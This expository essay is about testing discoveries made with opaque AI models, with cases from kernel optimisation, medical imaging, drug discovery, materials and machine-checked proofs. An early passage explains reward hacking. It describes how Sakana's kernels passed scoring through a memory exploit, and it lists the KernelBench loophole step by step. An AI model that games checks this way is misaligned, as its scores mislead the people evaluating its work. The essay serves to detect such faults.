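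Users of the social network X tried the kernels within days. One measured a threefold slowdown compared with the ordinary code, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, and OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer traced the problem to a bug in Sakana's code. The company then confirmed that its system had found a "memory exploit" that let some kernels avoid the check for correct answers. The updated article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reports that Sakana apologised, tightened its scoring code and promised to revise its paper. In a statement reproduced on Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana credited a reader known as main_horse with a test that exposed the fault.

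Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a guide to a widely used set of kernel-writing tasks, describes a loophole that shows how this can work:

1. The scoring program runs trusted code and leaves the correct answer in a block of the chip's memory.
2. It marks the block as free, but does not erase it.
3. It runs the new kernel, which asks for memory to hold its answer and receives the same block.
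4. The kernel does nothing and finishes immediately.
5. The scoring program reads the block, finds the correct answer and records a pass.

If the trusted code takes 10 milliseconds and the empty kernel takes 0.1, the recorded speedup is 100-fold. The guide also describes submissions that contain a new kernel but never run it, and others that just call an existing library.

Engineers call this reward hacking, meaning a system raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. It doesn't require intent to deceive. Suppose 1 in 10,000 variants happens to exploit a fault in the scoring code. After 10,000 independent attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one has done so. That variant is likely to have the highest score, so the search keeps it and builds on it. More searching therefore makes this kind of error more likely.

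Mathematics has clearer rules than software, but a scoring program may only approximate them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes applying Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which combines a language model with evolutionary search, to 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched or improved the best known results on some of them, but the paper also reports loopholes in scoring code.

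A simple invented problem shows what such a loophole can look like. Suppose the task is to find a function f that is never negative between 0 and 1 and has the smallest possible area under its curve. The correct answer is an area of 0. A computer cannot test every point separately, so the scoring program checks only x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Now consider:

f(x) = −100 × sin²(10πx)

This function is zero at all 11 points, so it passes. It is negative everywhere else, and its area is −50. Replacing 100 with a larger number gives a better score. Checking 1,001 points instead of 11 would catch this function, but not −100 × sin²(1000πx). A mathematician would immediately reject either one, because a function that is never negative cannot have an area below 0. In a harder problem, nobody knows the best possible score in advance, so a false record may look like a small, welcome improvement.

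### Why the scores gave no warning

In all four cases, the fault that helped a model in training or search also helped it in the test. The test samples carried the same tags, the held-out X-rays came from the same collections, and the same program selected and certified the kernels. More test data from the same source would have reduced the effect of luck but left the fault in place, so it would only have made researchers more certain of a wrong figure.

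People found the faults by examining something other than the score: the code, the names of the microbes, images from another hospital, or the speed of a kernel on their own machines. Expert surprise was useful in the cancer case, where the implausible microbes led Gihawi and colleagues to look more closely. They then showed how the error had arisen, rather than treating implausibility as a refutation.

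Their test on empty data also gives a rough estimate of how weakly the original scores supported the claim. Models with no information did at least as well as the published ones for 14 of 32 cancer types, or 44%. Even if a real microbial signature would always score that well, the likelihood ratio is only 1/0.44, or about 2.3, compared with 16 for the lab's test in the earlier example. Someone who had given the claim a 1 in 100 chance should have raised that to only about 2 in 100 after seeing a nearly perfect score.

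## How can a pattern found by an opaque model be tested?

Sceptics found the faults in the civil war, cancer and X-ray models only after publication. A team can look for many such faults before it publishes, even if nobody understands how its network works. It makes sense to start with the cheapest checks, because a weak result may fail them before anyone pays to collect data from new patients.

Suppose a hospital trains a network to detect early kidney disease in chest X-rays, where radiologists see no sign of it. The network reaches an AUC of 0.95 on held-out images.

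### Checks on the existing data

An audit of the data split takes a few days of reading. The auditor checks the code and file lists for patients who appear in both the training and test sets, near-copies of images, and processing steps that used the test images or the diagnoses. This can rule out the kinds of leakage the auditor thinks to look for, but not a shortcut. An audit can also miss the influence of test data on the researchers. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, points out that a team that has read an article based on certain data should, strictly speaking, not use the same data to test its next network design. In the kidney case, the audit finds nothing and the AUC stays at 0.95, which shows only that repeated patients do not explain the score.

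A simple baseline is a basic model that uses a few obvious facts. Here it could be a logistic regression on age and sex, which takes minutes to fit. If the regression did as well as the network, there would be no reason to think the X-rays show anything new. The regression reaches only 0.70, so the network is using more than age and sex. The extra information could still come from a fault in the data. In the civil war studies, the complex model beat the simple ones because it made better use of a leak.

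The team can then train a model only on suspected confounders, which are factors that could link the images to the diagnosis without being signs of the disease. The hospital has two scanners, one of them in the kidney clinic. That scanner took the X-rays of 93% of the ill patients and 7% of the healthy ones. A model given only the identity of the scanner that took each image reaches an AUC of 0.93. The team can't yet claim to have detected kidney disease, because the scanner's identity could account for nearly all of the network's score. However, this check doesn't show whether the network actually used that information. A low score from the confounder model would also have ruled out only the confounders the team tested.

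Shuffling the labels is a test for luck. The team reassigns the diagnoses to patients at random, trains and tests a new network in exactly the same way, and repeats this B times. If b of the shuffled runs score at least as well as the real one, then:

p = (1 + b)/(1 + B)

The p-value, p = (b + 1)/(B + 1), is the probability that the real run would rank at least this high if the images and diagnoses were unrelated. B is the number of random runs, and b is the number of those that scored at least as well as the real run. The formula adds 1 to both counts to include the real run, which would be just another random run if the images and diagnoses were unrelated. With B = 999 and b = 4, the real run is among the top five of 1,000, so p = 0.005.

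In the kidney case, none of 999 shuffled runs comes close to 0.95, so p = 0.001. By this test, luck does not explain the score. But a model that relies on a shortcut also passes easily, because shuffling breaks the link between scanner and diagnosis along with every other link. Scorzato distinguishes statistical errors, which have a known distribution, from systematic errors, such as distorted measurements or unbalanced samples. A p-value covers only statistical errors, and researchers need further assumptions to estimate systematic ones.

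Two changes make the test more useful. First, the team can shuffle diagnoses only among patients scanned on the same machine. The new networks can then still learn to recognize the scanner, and they score about 0.93. If 4 of the 999 reach 0.95, p is 0.005, which suggests that something besides the scanner's identity helps the real network. Second, the team can shuffle the diagnoses before processing the data rather than after. If the processing leaks the diagnoses into the data, as it did in the retracted cancer study, the shuffled runs will also score suspiciously well.

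### Altering the images

Researchers can cover, blur or change parts of an image to find out which ones matter. In the kidney case, the team covers the printed marks at the edges of the X-rays, and the AUC falls only to 0.94, so the marks are not the main source of the score. The team then trains a network on strips of empty background beside the patients' shoulders, and it still reaches 0.88. The scanner probably leaves traces across the whole image, such as a particular graininess, which can't be removed by covering one region at a time.

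Altering an image can also introduce features that worsen a model's performance. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained networks to diagnose diseases from chest X-rays and tested them on images from a different collection. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered the AUC from 0.742 to 0.696. Cropping the image to a rectangle around the lungs lowered it only to 0.738. The sharp edges of a mask may themselves lower the score, so a drop does not prove that the hidden part contained useful information.

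A more precise method is to change one property of the image and keep the rest realistic. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) does this with an image generator. The experiment used ten networks that detect fluid around the lungs. Their data contained an artificial link, of increasing strength across the networks, between the diagnosis and the direction of the X-ray (front to back or back to front). Changing only the direction altered the answer for 11% of images when there was no artificial link, and for 47% when the link was strongest. All ten networks had AUCs between 0.72 and 0.84 on real images, so AUC was a much weaker indicator of the problem. The method assumes that researchers have recorded every relevant confounder, and it can test only for shortcuts they have thought of.

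### Other hospitals and other methods

Testing at another hospital takes more work, since someone has to obtain the images and confirm the diagnoses. The choice of hospitals may also be narrow. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* cites a review of articles from 2015 to 2019, which found that the data for medical imaging models came largely from California, Massachusetts and New York, and that 34 US states supplied none.

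At a second hospital, where ill and healthy patients use the same scanners, the kidney network's AUC is 0.62. The original claim has failed, though a weak signal may remain. With 200 ill and 200 healthy patients, the margin of error is about 0.05, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 0.62 and 0.5.

The three scores are consistent with one another. If every ill patient at the first hospital is paired with every healthy one, the ill patient used the clinic's scanner and the healthy one used the other in 86.5% of pairs. Both used the same scanner in another 13%. If the network ranks patients by scanner first and gets 62% of the same-scanner pairs right, its AUC is 0.865 + 0.13 × 0.62, or about 0.95. The network could therefore have reached its original score using the scanner's identity and a weak sign of something else.

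That something else might be another confounder that both hospitals share, and repeating a test with the same flaw adds little evidence. Triangulation addresses this by using methods that are unlikely to share flaws. Suppose the X-rays that the network rates highest tend to show a slightly wider vein above the heart. A technician could measure this vein by ultrasound in other patients, without knowing who is ill. The X-ray scanner can't affect the ultrasound measurement, so if the ill patients have wider veins by this method too, the pattern probably reflects a real difference in their bodies. That difference might still come from age or another illness, which would affect the results of both methods.

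Training several different networks on the same images and trusting the patterns they share is easier, but Buckner warns that researchers need to know which design choices to vary. With the early image generators, a team that varied the number of layers but not how the filters moved could have found the checkerboard in every network and mistaken it for a real pattern. When a pattern is new, researchers often don't know which design choice might have caused it.

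The most expensive check is a preregistered prediction. Before collecting any data, the team publishes what it expects, how many patients it will examine and how it will analyse the data. It might predict, for example, that among the next 500 patients at a third hospital, the vein will be wider in ill patients than in healthy patients of the same age and sex. This prevents the team from trying many analyses and reporting only the best, or from deciding afterwards that it had meant some other result. It does not remove flaws that the new data share with the old. If the prediction succeeds, the team can claim to have found a weak sign of kidney disease, which is far less than the 0.95 suggested. If it fails, the 0.62 was probably due to another confounder.

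### Recorded race in X-rays

One real result has undergone many of these checks and remains unexplained. Radiologists generally believe that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to do so on three American collections covering about 209,000 patients in total. The labels were patients' self-reported race, which the researchers treat as a social category, not a biological one. They included only Asian, Black and White patients because other groups were too small or inconsistently recorded.

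On held-out images from the same collection, three network designs reached AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99. Networks trained on one collection and tested on another reached 0.91 to 0.98, depending on the collection and the racial group. The method also worked on chest CT scans, with an AUC of 0.96 on held-out scans and about 0.9 on scans from elsewhere. It worked less well on mammograms, with an AUC of 0.81.

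Gichoya and colleagues then gave models only the facts that they suspected of acting as confounders:

| Information given to the model | AUC from this information alone | AUC from images in the same collection |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Recorded diagnoses | up to 0.61 | 0.94–0.97 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | 0.65 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Breast density and age (mammograms) | 0.61 | 0.81 |

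They also clipped the images' brightest pixels to remove information about bone density. The networks still reached AUCs of about 0.95, although some bone may have remained visible. Networks also did well after a filter had removed so much structure that radiologists could not tell the pictures were X-rays. In most cases, networks did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. Restricting the data to one type of equipment or a single hospital location made little difference.

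These results make several simple explanations unlikely, but the paper's summary goes too far in claiming that the networks do not rely on proxies for race or on differences in imaging. The discussion section acknowledges that a combination of features could be partly responsible. Many weak clues can add up to a high score, as in Goh's ensembles. If the clues were independent and followed bell curves, about 55 of them with an AUC of only 0.60 each would be enough to reach 0.97. The paper also reports, but hardly discusses, an AUC of only 0.75 after training on data with the same distribution of diseases in each group. Balancing a collection usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set may account for part of the drop.

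According to Sutariya and Petersen, William Lotter found in 2024 that technical settings, such as the position from which staff take the X-ray, contribute substantially to networks' recognition of race. Lotter also reported that correcting for these factors reduced networks' tendency to overlook disease more often in some racial groups. Position can vary on a single machine, because patients who are too ill to stand often have their X-rays taken lying down, so Gichoya and colleagues' single-machine test doesn't rule out its influence. But position alone could hardly produce an AUC of 0.97. If 60% of one group and 40% of another had their X-rays taken lying down, knowing the position would give an AUC of 0.60.

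Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether a network can identify race without any structure in the image. They used only the number of pixels in each shade of grey, not their positions. According to Sutariya and Petersen, these counts were enough. This doesn't settle where the information comes from, since the shades depend on the exposure and the image-processing software as well as the patient's tissues.

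In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language and image models to describe how two sets of X-rays differ. They trained a network to classify patients as White, Asian or Black, with about 75% accuracy, and compared the X-rays it most confidently labelled White with those it most confidently labelled Asian. The leading differences included the position of tubes and implanted devices, and Asian patients' images more often looked normal. Shen and colleagues conclude that race prediction depends largely on factors other than biology. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the network may not use the differences they found. Their system also ranked the correct difference first in only 47% of cases on its own benchmark. Tubes and disease can't fully explain race prediction, since Gichoya and colleagues' network reached 0.94 on X-rays with no abnormal findings.

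Results from other kinds of data are mixed. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart at other institutions, but their race predictions were less accurate and did not transfer well. Its experiments suggest that the networks inferred race from known confounders. For mammograms, however, *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* reports an AUC of 0.95, well above the earlier 0.81. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, so the information is not confined to images.

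It is also uncertain how much networks use race when diagnosing disease. Sutariya and Petersen took networks trained for diagnosis, kept their weights fixed, and trained a small model to predict race from their internal values. The AUC was only 0.64, and 0.62 on a different collection. Sutariya and Petersen had already taken several steps to reduce bias, so other networks may carry more information about race. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that one large chest X-ray model encoded significantly more information about race than radiologists could read from the images.

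There is strong evidence that networks can predict recorded race from chest X-rays. Nobody has shown whether the information comes mainly from patients' bodies, their illnesses or the way staff take the images. A hospital could help test the last possibility by randomly assigning patients who can stand to different machines and exposure settings, and X-raying them all in the same position. If networks still reached 0.97, differences in those settings between racial groups could not explain the result.

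### Why heat maps are weak evidence

A heat map, or saliency map, colours the pixels that matter most to a network's answer. One common method calculates, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Such maps are quick to compute and look like explanations, so researchers may be tempted to use them instead of the slower checks.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, which destroys its ability to classify images, and drew the maps again. The maps from some methods changed, but those from others looked much the same. The maps that barely changed mostly traced edges and shapes, and people could easily mistake a neat outline of an object for evidence that the network had recognized it.

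A map that depends on the weights can still mislead. A network might add up the brightness of all 10,000 pixels in an image and answer "ill" if the total is high. Every pixel has the same effect on the total, so the map is a uniform grey, which doesn't show that overall brightness decides the answer. A network that recognizes a scanner by the graininess of the whole image could produce a similarly uninformative map.

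In the race study, Gichoya and colleagues drew heat maps for seven collections and found no region that consistently informed the networks' decisions. When they covered the highlighted regions, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or higher, so the rest of the image also contained information about race. Heat maps are still useful for choosing what to alter next. If a map highlights a printed mark, for example, the team can cover the mark and measure the effect.

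### Filtering results by what scientists already know

Scientists can also compare a model's outputs with independent knowledge of the subject. Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, develops this idea for generative models, which produce complex objects such as molecular structures or weather maps. He argues that such models will always make some errors of their own, which he calls hallucinations, and that nobody can trace these errors to a particular fault in the weights. Scientists can still draw reliable conclusions if they build a procedure around the model that removes or flags doubtful outputs.

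His main example is AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold 2. It sometimes predicts a compact shape for a part of a protein that has no stable shape. The program therefore generates many candidate structures and ranks them, using both its estimate of its own errors and rules from chemistry and biology. The ranking penalizes structures in which atoms overlap and favours those that leave more of the protein exposed to the surrounding liquid, as unstable parts usually are. The top-ranked structure comes with a confidence score for the neighbourhood of each atom, so biologists know which parts to treat with caution. AlphaFold 3's developers checked these scores on proteins that were not in the training data.

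SEEDS, a weather model, typically generates 512 possible weather maps, and forecasters use the whole set to estimate probabilities. Physically impossible maps do little harm to these estimates if they are rare and don't all err in the same direction. The developers compared the resulting probabilities with past weather.

Rathkopf acknowledges that his approach needs a mature science, because scientists may not be able to build a reliable filter without established knowledge. An alternative method discards outputs unlike the training data. It removed 95% of hallucinations in tests on artificial data, but Rathkopf objects that in real research it may also remove discoveries.

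He doesn't make this objection to filters based on scientific knowledge, but they can have the same drawback. AlphaFold favors exposed structures, which is reasonable on average but would count against the correct answer if a part that biologists believed to be unstable in fact folded tightly. The drawback is more serious when true results often conflict with what scientists believe. In the earlier example of a lab with 1,000 candidates, 8 real signs of disease and 49.5 false ones passed the first test. Suppose a filter based on medical knowledge removes 90% of the false signs and 25% of the real ones. That leaves 6 real signs and about 5 false ones, so 55% of the remaining findings are true. But if most of the real signs contradict current medical knowledge, the filter might remove 75% of them, leaving only 2. Then 29% of the remaining findings are true.

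Marking a result as doubtful is safer than deleting it, at least when further tests are practical. A strict filter based on what radiologists believed before 2022 would have deleted the finding that networks can predict race from X-rays, even though the finding holds across three large collections.

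## What do a laboratory test and a machine-checked proof establish?

Scientists have to study a network to find out how it recognizes race in X-rays, because the surprising result is the network's performance. If a network suggests a drug or a theorem, they can test the drug or prove the theorem without studying the network. Duede argues that the network's opacity doesn't matter in those cases, though he accepts that it is a problem when the output itself is the finding, since nobody can examine the reasons behind the output.

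### A hint about knots

One of Duede's cases comes from the mathematics of knots. A knot has geometric properties, which describe the shape of the space around it, and algebraic ones, such as a whole number called the signature. Mathematicians suspected a connection between the two kinds but had no precise idea of what it was. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, looked for one as follows:

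1. They trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric properties. It was right for about 78% of held-out knots, compared with about 25% for guessing.
2. They calculated how strongly the network's error responded to each property. Three numbers stood out. Two are the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ, which describes a short loop around the knot's strand. The third, λ, describes a long loop that runs along the strand.
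3. They combined these into a new quantity, the natural slope, which is the real part of λ/μ. The signature seemed to be about half of it. For example, if μ = 1 + i and λ = 8.2, then λ/μ = 4.1 − 4.1i, so the slope is 4.1 and the signature should be near 2.
4. They conjectured that the gap between the slope and twice the signature could not exceed a fixed multiple of the knot's volume plus a constant. Several large data sets agreed with this, but the team then constructed knots that broke the rule.
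5. They added another geometric property, the injectivity radius, and proved a corrected version:

|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

Step 2 uses the same kind of calculation as many heat maps, which are weak evidence about what a network has learned. This weakness did little harm here, because a bad hint would only have wasted the mathematicians' time. The failed conjecture also supports Duede's argument, because the data supported the conjecture and the team found the mistake by doing mathematics rather than by looking inside the network. The final theorem would be just as secure however someone had come up with the natural slope.

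### Halicin

Laboratory tests can play the same role. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*, Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) grew the bacterium *E. coli* with each of 2,335 molecules and found that 120 strongly inhibited its growth. They trained a neural network to predict this inhibition from a molecule's structure, then used it to score molecules from a library of existing drugs and drug candidates, and later from a huge online database.

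| Source of molecules | Molecules scored | Molecules tested | Inhibited growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug library, highest scores | 6,111 | 99 | 51 |
| Drug library, lowest scores | the same 6,111 | 63 | 2 |
| Online database | more than 107 million | 23 | 8 |

About 5% of the training molecules worked, compared with 52% of the library's top 99. If the library had the same base rate as the training set, ranking in the top 99 raised a molecule's odds of working about 20-fold. Almost half of the top 99 still failed, but the team found the failures by testing each molecule on bacteria.

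One of the 51 successes was halicin, a molecule that researchers had studied as a possible diabetes drug. Its structure is unlike that of common antibiotics. It killed several kinds of drug-resistant bacteria in the laboratory and treated two kinds of infection in mice. Further experiments suggested that it works by disturbing the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane.

None of this evidence depends on the network, but the mouse experiments can't show that halicin is safe or effective in people.

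### Claims that nobody can check another way

Duede's argument applies only if scientists have another way to support the claim. He cites protein structure prediction as a case where people treat a network's outputs as findings. A laboratory can determine a protein's structure by experiment, but AlphaFold's developers have released more than 200 million predicted structures, far too many to check individually.

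Acting on a prediction sometimes makes it impossible to check whether the prediction was right. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will have a stroke within a week, so her doctor gives her a preventive drug. If she has no stroke, either the drug worked or the model was wrong. A trial with many patients could show how often such predictions are right, but not whether this one was. A prediction may also be impossible to check because the evidence is lost, as when a network restores the missing words of a damaged inscription and no other copy survives.

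In these cases people have to rely on the model's track record or on general knowledge of the subject. This limits Duede's argument but doesn't refute it, because he never claimed that opacity is always harmless.

### The A-Lab's new materials

Even when scientists can run a separate test, they may misread its results. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. Computer calculations supplied a list of compounds that should be stable. Software planned the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software identified the products from X-ray measurements. The paper reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

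The measurements used X-ray diffraction. When X-rays reflect off layers of atoms, they produce a peak in brightness at an angle that depends on the distance d at which the layers repeat:

λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. Detectors record the angle 2θ. Suppose a material contains two metals, A and B, in layers 4 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). X-rays with a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms give a peak at about 22°. If layers of A alternate with layers of B, the pattern repeats only every 8 ångströms, which adds a peak at about 11°. If the two metals are mixed at random in every layer, the layers are alike on average and this extra peak is missing.

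Apart from the extra peak, the ordered and disordered versions can look almost the same. If only the disordered version is already known, the claim of novelty depends on that peak. It may be very faint if the two metals scatter X-rays similarly.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the A-Lab's measurements and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. They thought about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. They also found the automatic analysis of the X-ray patterns unreliable. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, acknowledged that human experts could analyse the patterns better, but said the work was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

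The robots made real powders, and the X-ray measurements did not depend on the earlier calculations. But the calculations assumed that each element had its own place in the crystal, and the software looked for those same ordered structures in the X-ray patterns, so the prediction and its confirmation shared a flaw. If halicin had failed, it would have been obvious, because the bacteria would have kept growing.

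### What Lean checks

A long mathematical proof may contain an error that no reader notices. In formal verification, someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer checks that every step follows from the earlier steps, the definitions and a few basic assumptions called axioms. The computer checks the proof in the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

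In Lean, authors can mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry" or add axioms of their own, so reviewers check that a finished proof contains neither. If it passes and the checking software has no fault, the formal theorem follows from the standard axioms. That is stronger evidence than any held-out score, but only for the exact statement in the code.

Mathematicians therefore have to ask three separate questions about a machine-checked proof:

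- Is the formal statement the intended one?
- Is the formal proof valid?
- Does the written proof match the formal proof?

Lean checks only whether a proof is valid, not whether the formal statement matches the intended one. Goldbach's conjecture, which remains unproven, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose an author mistakenly defined "prime" to include every odd number. Lean would then accept a very short proof, because any even number above 2 is 1 plus another odd number, as in 100 = 1 + 99. The proof would be valid, but it would not prove Goldbach's conjecture.

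Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that a written proof can be wrong even when its Lean version is right. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The faulty proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². The Lean check established that the theorem was true, but not that the written proof was correct.

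### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026, in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company announced that an internal AI system had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid with velocity u. The terms on the right are the effects of pressure p, internal friction with strength ν, and an external force f, such as gravity. The condition ∇·u = 0 means the fluid is incompressible. The problem is whether a flow that starts smooth can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Real fluids can't do this, so a blow-up would show that the equations sometimes fail to describe them. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for an answer since 2000.

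According to OpenAI, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company began the effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Clay problems. Its agents reached a proof after about 88 hours and 2.7 million messages, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. The newsletter The Rundown AI describes a 166-page manuscript in which a fluid starts at rest and a smooth external force drives its velocity to infinity. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, subject to further scrutiny.

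### Did it answer the intended question?

The Clay Institute's official description of the Navier-Stokes problem allows four kinds of solution. Options A and B are proofs that a fluid with no external force always stays smooth, in infinite space or in a pattern that repeats through space. Options C and D are proofs that smoothness can break down in those two settings, and they permit an external force. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI said it had proved both C and D but did not intend to claim the prize.

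Howlett (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had been working on the problem without a force, to find out whether a fluid's own motion can cause a blow-up. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had instead spent several years developing a way to construct a force that causes one. On 7 September, two other mathematicians used this method, with help from AI, to produce a blow-up in a fluid without friction. Less than a day later, OpenAI announced its result for fluids with friction.

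Córdoba defends the use of a force by arguing that every known fluid is subject to one. But the force in OpenAI's proof is very contrived, unlike anything that could occur in nature. On 18 September three mathematicians posted a proof that the blow-up disappears without the force, so OpenAI's method can't be extended to the problem most experts care about. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, told Howlett that OpenAI's proof settles the Clay problem but leaves open the most important question about the equations.

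The dispute is therefore about what "intended" means. The result fits the official wording, which explicitly permits a force, but doesn't answer the question that most researchers wanted the prize to settle. Lean can't show which question was intended, because it checks a proof of whatever statement people give it. The theorem is still true with the force included, but it is less informative about real fluids.

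### Does the written proof match the Lean proof?

Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of OpenAI's manuscript with the Lean code and found that they differ. One difference is in Lemma 8.6, an intermediate result about functions that repeat in two directions. Let N be the operation that measures how fast such a function changes along a certain fixed direction. The lemma concerns N⁻¹, which undoes N. If ‖F‖ᵣ stands for the largest size reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order r, the two versions are:

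written proof: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean proof: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here Cₘ and Kₘ are constants that do not depend on F. The Lean version is weaker because it needs m + 5 derivatives of F to control m derivatives of the result, while the written version needs only m + 4.

The reason for the extra derivative is easiest to see by splitting F into waves of different frequencies k:

1. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the size of its waves shrinks at least as fast as (1 + |k|)^−(m+4).
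2. Taking m derivatives can enlarge each wave by a factor of about |k|ᵐ.
3. Undoing N can enlarge it by another factor of about 1 + |k|.
4. Together, these leave waves no larger than a constant times (1 + |k|)⁻³.

The number of waves with a frequency near r grows in proportion to r, so their combined size near r is at most about r × r⁻³ = r⁻². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite, so the written bound works. The Lean proof uses the exponent −4 instead of −3, which makes the sum converge faster but requires the extra derivative. By this calculation, both bounds are correct, and the mismatch is not evidence of an error in the written lemma.

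The second difference, which is larger, is in how the two proofs limit the effect of pressure. Option C requires that no smooth solution exist, so besides finding a solution that blows up, the proof has to rule out a second one that stays smooth, and it needs the limit for this step. The written limit depends only on the size of the difference between the two solutions, while the Lean limit also depends on how steeply that difference varies and is proved by a different argument.

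Bastounis and colleagues also show GPT-6 Astra agreeing that the versions differ. This adds little evidence because their prompts stated their suspicion, but the code they quote makes the differences clear. They say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct.

They trace such mismatches to the way AI systems produce formal proofs. The system uses the written proof as a guide and keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it. If a written step is wrong or merely inconvenient, the system can replace it, and nothing in the procedure compares the new step with the original. Translating the finished code back into English does not solve the problem, because someone would still have to check the translation.

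According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the study, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs. If both are right, the theorem is proved, but people who study the 166 pages to learn why it is true can't rely on the Lean check to catch mistakes in those pages.

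Bastounis and colleagues also argue, more generally, that resolving ambiguities in mathematical writing can be harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. No computer can solve the halting problem in every case, so a perfect automatic translator for all texts is impossible. Specialists can still compare a particular manuscript with its code, as the paper does.

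### Hundreds of proofs at once

On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds more mathematical manuscripts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems, 63% of which OpenAI claimed to have fully solved. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, although repairs are normal in advanced mathematics.

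The statements are harder to check in a release of this size. A specialist may need only an afternoon to compare one short theorem with its Lean version, but hundreds of results from different fields require many specialists. The Lean proofs also don't cover the other 58% of the results.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, including a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), an assumption behind hundreds of papers in computer science. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves three variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, explains that under ETH every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time, for some fixed c above 0.

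OpenAI's paper gives an algorithm whose running time is, apart from less important factors:

2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n)))

For the hypothesis to be true, the exponent divided by n would have to stay above some fixed positive number. In the new algorithm this ratio falls towards 0 as n grows, but extremely slowly. The O allows for an unspecified constant. If that constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent is about 0.97n for a million variables and still about 0.66n when n is 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits. The result can therefore refute the hypothesis without making any practical puzzle easier to solve. The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* quotes OpenAI's warning that practical improvements "will require significant further research".

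The Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper, so again the formal and written versions do not match exactly. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's model found the proof on 16 October and the company checked it in Lean the next day. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who introduced the hypothesis, agreed to examine the work with Ryan Williams of MIT, but warned against treating their involvement as certification.

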